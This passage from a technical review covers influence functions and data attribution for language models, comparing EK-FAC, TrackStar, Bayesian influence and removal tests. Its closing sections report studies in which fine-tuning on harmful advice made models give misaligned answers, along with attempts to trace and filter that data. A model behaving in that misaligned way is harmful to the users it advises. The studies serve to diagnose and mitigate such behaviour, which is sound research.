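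Agreement between two gradients also doesn't show that either predicts the effect of a full removal. In the two-weight model, both gradients are zero for example B, but removing B entirely has a nonzero effect.

### Covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

Bayesian influence functions also work with a distribution of models, but they use models close to the one that training produced. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give each set of parameters θ a probability proportional to

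exp(−Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

where θ̂ is the trained model. Parameters are more likely if they have a low training loss and lie close to θ̂, and γ controls how close. The influence of example i on an output f is the derivative of f's average over this distribution with respect to the example's weight. Differentiating the exponential gives

−Cov(Lᵢ, f)

If f is the loss on a test example, a positive covariance means that parameter settings with a higher loss on the training example also tend to have a higher loss on the test example. Giving the training example more weight should then lower both losses, and removing it should raise the test loss.

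When both losses are nearly linear around θ̂ and the total loss is quadratic, the covariance equals ∇Lᵢᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇f, where H is the Hessian of the total training loss. This matches the damped influence function. Over a wider region, the covariance also includes curvature.

In the two-weight model, the ordinary influence estimate for B is zero. With γ = 1, w₂ varies around 1 with a variance of ½, and the covariance of B's loss with itself is 0.125, so the Bayesian estimate is that removing B raises the loss on B by 0.125. Retraining from the original starting weights would raise it by 0.5. The Bayesian estimate is therefore too small, but it does show that B matters.

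To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained model and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards θ̂. They record the losses on the training and test examples along the way. The method needs no Hessian and works with any differentiable network. However, the result depends on γ and the other sampling settings, and there is no established way to choose them.

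They tested the method by retraining a ResNet-9 on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Its LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher on smaller datasets and slightly lower on larger ones, and both methods beat TRAK. The extra curvature terms therefore seem to have helped little in this test, or sampling errors may have offset their benefit. EK-FAC was also about five times faster on this network, which has only about two million parameters.

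The Bayesian method may be more useful for large models, because it doesn't have to fit an approximate Hessian first. On the largest language models that Kreer and colleagues timed, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts. Retraining at that scale took too much compute, so they could not check whether the Bayesian method was as accurate there.

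## Influence estimates in language models

An influence function needs an inverse Hessian and a gradient for every training example, and both become unmanageable in a language model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, put a single training example's gradient at 16 gigabytes. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation and compress the gradients, which adds errors to those of the linear estimate.

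### Three substitutes for the Hessian

The simplest substitute is the identity matrix, which reduces the influence score to the dot product of the two gradients. This score, called gradient similarity, is a linear estimate of how training on example z once more would change the test loss. One small step of gradient descent on z moves the parameters by −η∇L_z, which changes the test loss by about −η∇L_test · ∇L_z. An influence function instead estimates how the test loss changes when the example's weight changes and the parameters settle at a new minimum.

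Gradient similarity can rank training examples differently once it is adjusted for curvature. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Example A has the gradient (10, 0), example B has (0, 1), and the test gradient is (1, 1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. Dividing each score by the curvature in that example's direction gives A 0.1 and B 1, which puts B first.

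TrackStar, described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), estimates the curvature by averaging ggᵀ over the training examples, where g is an example's gradient. *Under the Influence* points out that the resulting autocorrelation matrix only loosely approximates the Hessian, because it uses the words that come next in the text instead of words sampled from the model's predictions.

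TrackStar also mixes in the same matrix computed from the test questions, with a weight of 90% or 99%. This discounts gradient directions that all the questions share, such as those that come from their template. The mixing helps find text about a particular fact, but it makes each question's score depend on the other questions in the test set. The score therefore no longer estimates the effect of any specific change to the training data.

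EK-FAC stays closest to the influence function. In a linear layer, one token's contribution to the weight gradient is the product of the layer's input a and the loss gradient δ at its output. An older method, K-FAC, treats a and δ as independent, so it stores only one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this cuts the number of curvature entries from 5.6 trillion to 10 million. Both methods ignore curvature that links different layers.

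K-FAC's independence assumption can make its estimate wrong even for a single weight. Suppose a² is 1 and δ² is 9 for half the tokens, and a² is 9 and δ² is 1 for the other half. The average of a²δ² is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages and gets 5 × 5 = 25. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct 9 here.

| Method | Substitute for the Hessian | What the score approximates |
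|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Identity matrix | The effect of one more small training step on the example |
| TrackStar | Autocorrelation of training and test gradients | Influence, with directions common to the test questions discounted |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, with corrected eigenvalues | The damped influence function, and so the proximal Bregman response |

### Compression and normalization

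Random projection shortens a gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. Dot products between the shortened gradients are right on average but noisy. With 65,536 numbers per example, the length Chang and colleagues used, the typical error in the cosine of the angle between two gradients is about 0.004, which is enough to hide a weak relationship. Even at this length, the gradients for 365 million web passages filled 87 terabytes.

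For a fixed amount of storage, it seems better to store many numbers approximately than a few precisely. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) found this for GPT-2 when storing each layer's projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices. Heo and colleagues keep only the sign of each number, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, their scores predicted the results of retraining better than other compressed scores that needed 16 times the storage. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they compared the compressed scores with uncompressed EK-FAC scores. This comparison can show that compression does little harm, but not that the EK-FAC scores were right.

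Many methods also divide each gradient by its norm. This stops long, irrelevant documents with large gradients from dominating the rankings, but it discards the size of the estimated effect. If the test gradient is (1, 0), a training gradient of (6, 8) has a dot product of 6 and a cosine of 0.6, while a gradient of (0.5, 0) has a dot product of 0.5 and a cosine of 1. Normalization ranks the second example higher, although its estimated effect is one twelfth as large.

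Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that normalization helped, even for finding examples with large effects. They took a model with 8 billion parameters, trained it for one more step on a top-ranked sentence, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer. Without any curvature correction, normalizing the gradients increased the average rise from 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points. If the original scores had been accurate, discarding the size of the gradients should have reduced this rise. They conclude that normalization removes noise.

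### How Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They didn't compare the scores with retraining, which would have taken far too much compute and which, they argued, influence functions don't approximate. Their target was the proximal Bregman response, which keeps the new model close to the trained one.

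Grosse and colleagues calculated this response for 500 random training examples in several small networks, and approximated it with many optimization steps in an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the response about as well as those of LiSSA, a much slower iterative solver, and better than gradient similarity did. This is good evidence that EK-FAC solves the equations well enough. It doesn't show whether the response resembles the effect of retraining, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't repeat the check on the larger models.

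Their scores also suggested that most answers depend on very many training sequences. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the model's whole response by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight responses they plotted.

### A test with known training data

*Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, tests whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. The researchers split the training text into sentences with and without a certain property. They trained one GPT-2-style model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the test questions the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered for those questions.

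The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". To isolate the pattern, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

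The experiments compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. They used K-FAC rather than EK-FAC because EK-FAC's correction barely changed the results. The table shows results for the largest grammar model and two models tested on facts, one of them trained on Wikipedia.

| Property | Accuracy with the data → without it | Best share of the top ten, influence methods | Keyword search |
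|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 98.1% → 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% → 44.5% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% → 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 75.0% → 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public text | 18.8% → 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% → 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

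K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so curvature seems worth estimating. The amount of training data made only a modest difference, except that the methods found more of the reflexive sentences in models trained on less text.

The perfect keyword score for reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive, and subtracting their keyword scores leaves a search for that one word. For facts, the same subtraction leaves a search for the answer alone. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" becomes a search for "France", which finds many sentences that never mention Paris.

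The low scores for facts are also hard to interpret. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, and most of them also named one of the two things. The researchers think such short texts rank highly because of normalization. But a sentence that mentions only Paris could still make the model more likely to answer "Paris". In the grammar tests, most of the sentences without the target pattern had a related one, such as "The boy hurt his knee" when the target was "The boy hurt himself". The tests count sentences that name only one of the two things, or have only a related pattern, as misses even if they affected the model.

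### Relevant text and influential text

Finding relevant text is a weaker test than predicting the effect of removing it, because a method can find relevant text without using the model. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, which doesn't use the model, ranked a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar. But one training step on the sentences BM25 retrieved raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar retrieved. A step on sentences already known to state the fact raised it by 0.52.

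This result favours TrackStar, but an extra training step measures what an example would add to the finished model rather than what the model would lack without it. These two quantities differ when many examples teach the same thing. Suppose a model trained on n documents about a fact reproduces that fact with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With one document, removing it lowers the probability by 0.5. With ten, removing one lowers it by about 0.001, but removing all ten lowers it by 0.999. The ten separate effects add up to only about 0.01, so even perfect estimates of them would make the documents look almost irrelevant.

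Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied this redundancy directly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on documents about invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned the answers only from those documents. As they went from 1 to 50 documents per function, the share of the right documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share for EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

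Some of that decline could be correct, since each document matters less when there are 49 others. But saturation also contributed, as it did for the confident predictions in the section on gradient times input. The gradient of a token's usual loss, −log p, contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The model is often most confident about the tokens that state a well-learned fact, so those tokens contribute little to the score.

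Yu and colleagues removed this factor by taking the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead. They also averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, to keep irrelevant text from diluting the score. In one test with 50 documents per function, these two changes raised gradient similarity's recall from 0.01 to 1.00, so the gradients already contained the information needed to find the relevant documents.

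Training minimized the usual loss, so its tiny gradient on a well-learned token correctly reflects that giving the token slightly more weight would change almost nothing. Removing the document completely is a much larger change. Although the new score isn't a better derivative, the log-odds gradient may better estimate the effect of removal because it doesn't vanish as the model becomes confident.

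### Removing the top-scored data

Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts and the texts that state them. They removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the most documents removed, accuracy dropped by 8% when TRAK used the usual loss and by 40% when it used log-odds. With both changes, the drop rose from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than recall because it shows that the model depended on the documents.

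*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar result for planted false facts, such as text with "Italy" changed to "Canada". Retraining without the ten highest-scoring examples for each name reduced the false answers more when the scores came from attribution methods than when they came from simpler baselines.

Removal can also show that text is valuable when a relevance test would count it as a miss. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with about 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that matched their rules for it, then selected the 60,000 sentences with the highest EK-FAC scores from the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They retrained without these 60,000 sentences, keeping the same initial parameters and data order.

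Removing the sentences chosen with EK-FAC lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every pattern and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less than removing the EK-FAC sentences. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself, in the five cases where there were enough of them. Removing the sentences chosen with EK-FAC for a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the sentences chosen for each pattern weren't just useful in general.

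These tests show that the scores identify influential groups, but not that the sum of the scores would predict the size of the drop. Redundancy is a reason to doubt that it would.

The results are weaker for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice. About 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were then misaligned. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, averaging over 12 runs:

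| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

Deleting the worst examples did not fix the model, probably because the data was redundant. Training on a random 5% of the examples made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of them. The scores were still informative. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the most influential tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with a random tenth, and with the least influential tenth it was about 20 points lower. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, and the scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

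Filtering can also work without an influence estimate. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on an equal mix of harmful and harmless examples. They compared influence functions with a method that only measures how far each example's activations point in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil". In many cases, removing the examples this method ranked highest worked about as well as using influence functions, and the method took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161. The best results came from influence functions that used the activation along this direction as the output, instead of the loss on a particular response.

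*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) also relies on activations. It traces a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to pairs of preferred and rejected answers in the model's training data. Removing the identified pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. Methods that never estimate the effect of removing an example can also pass these tests, so passing them is only weak evidence that an influence estimate is accurate.
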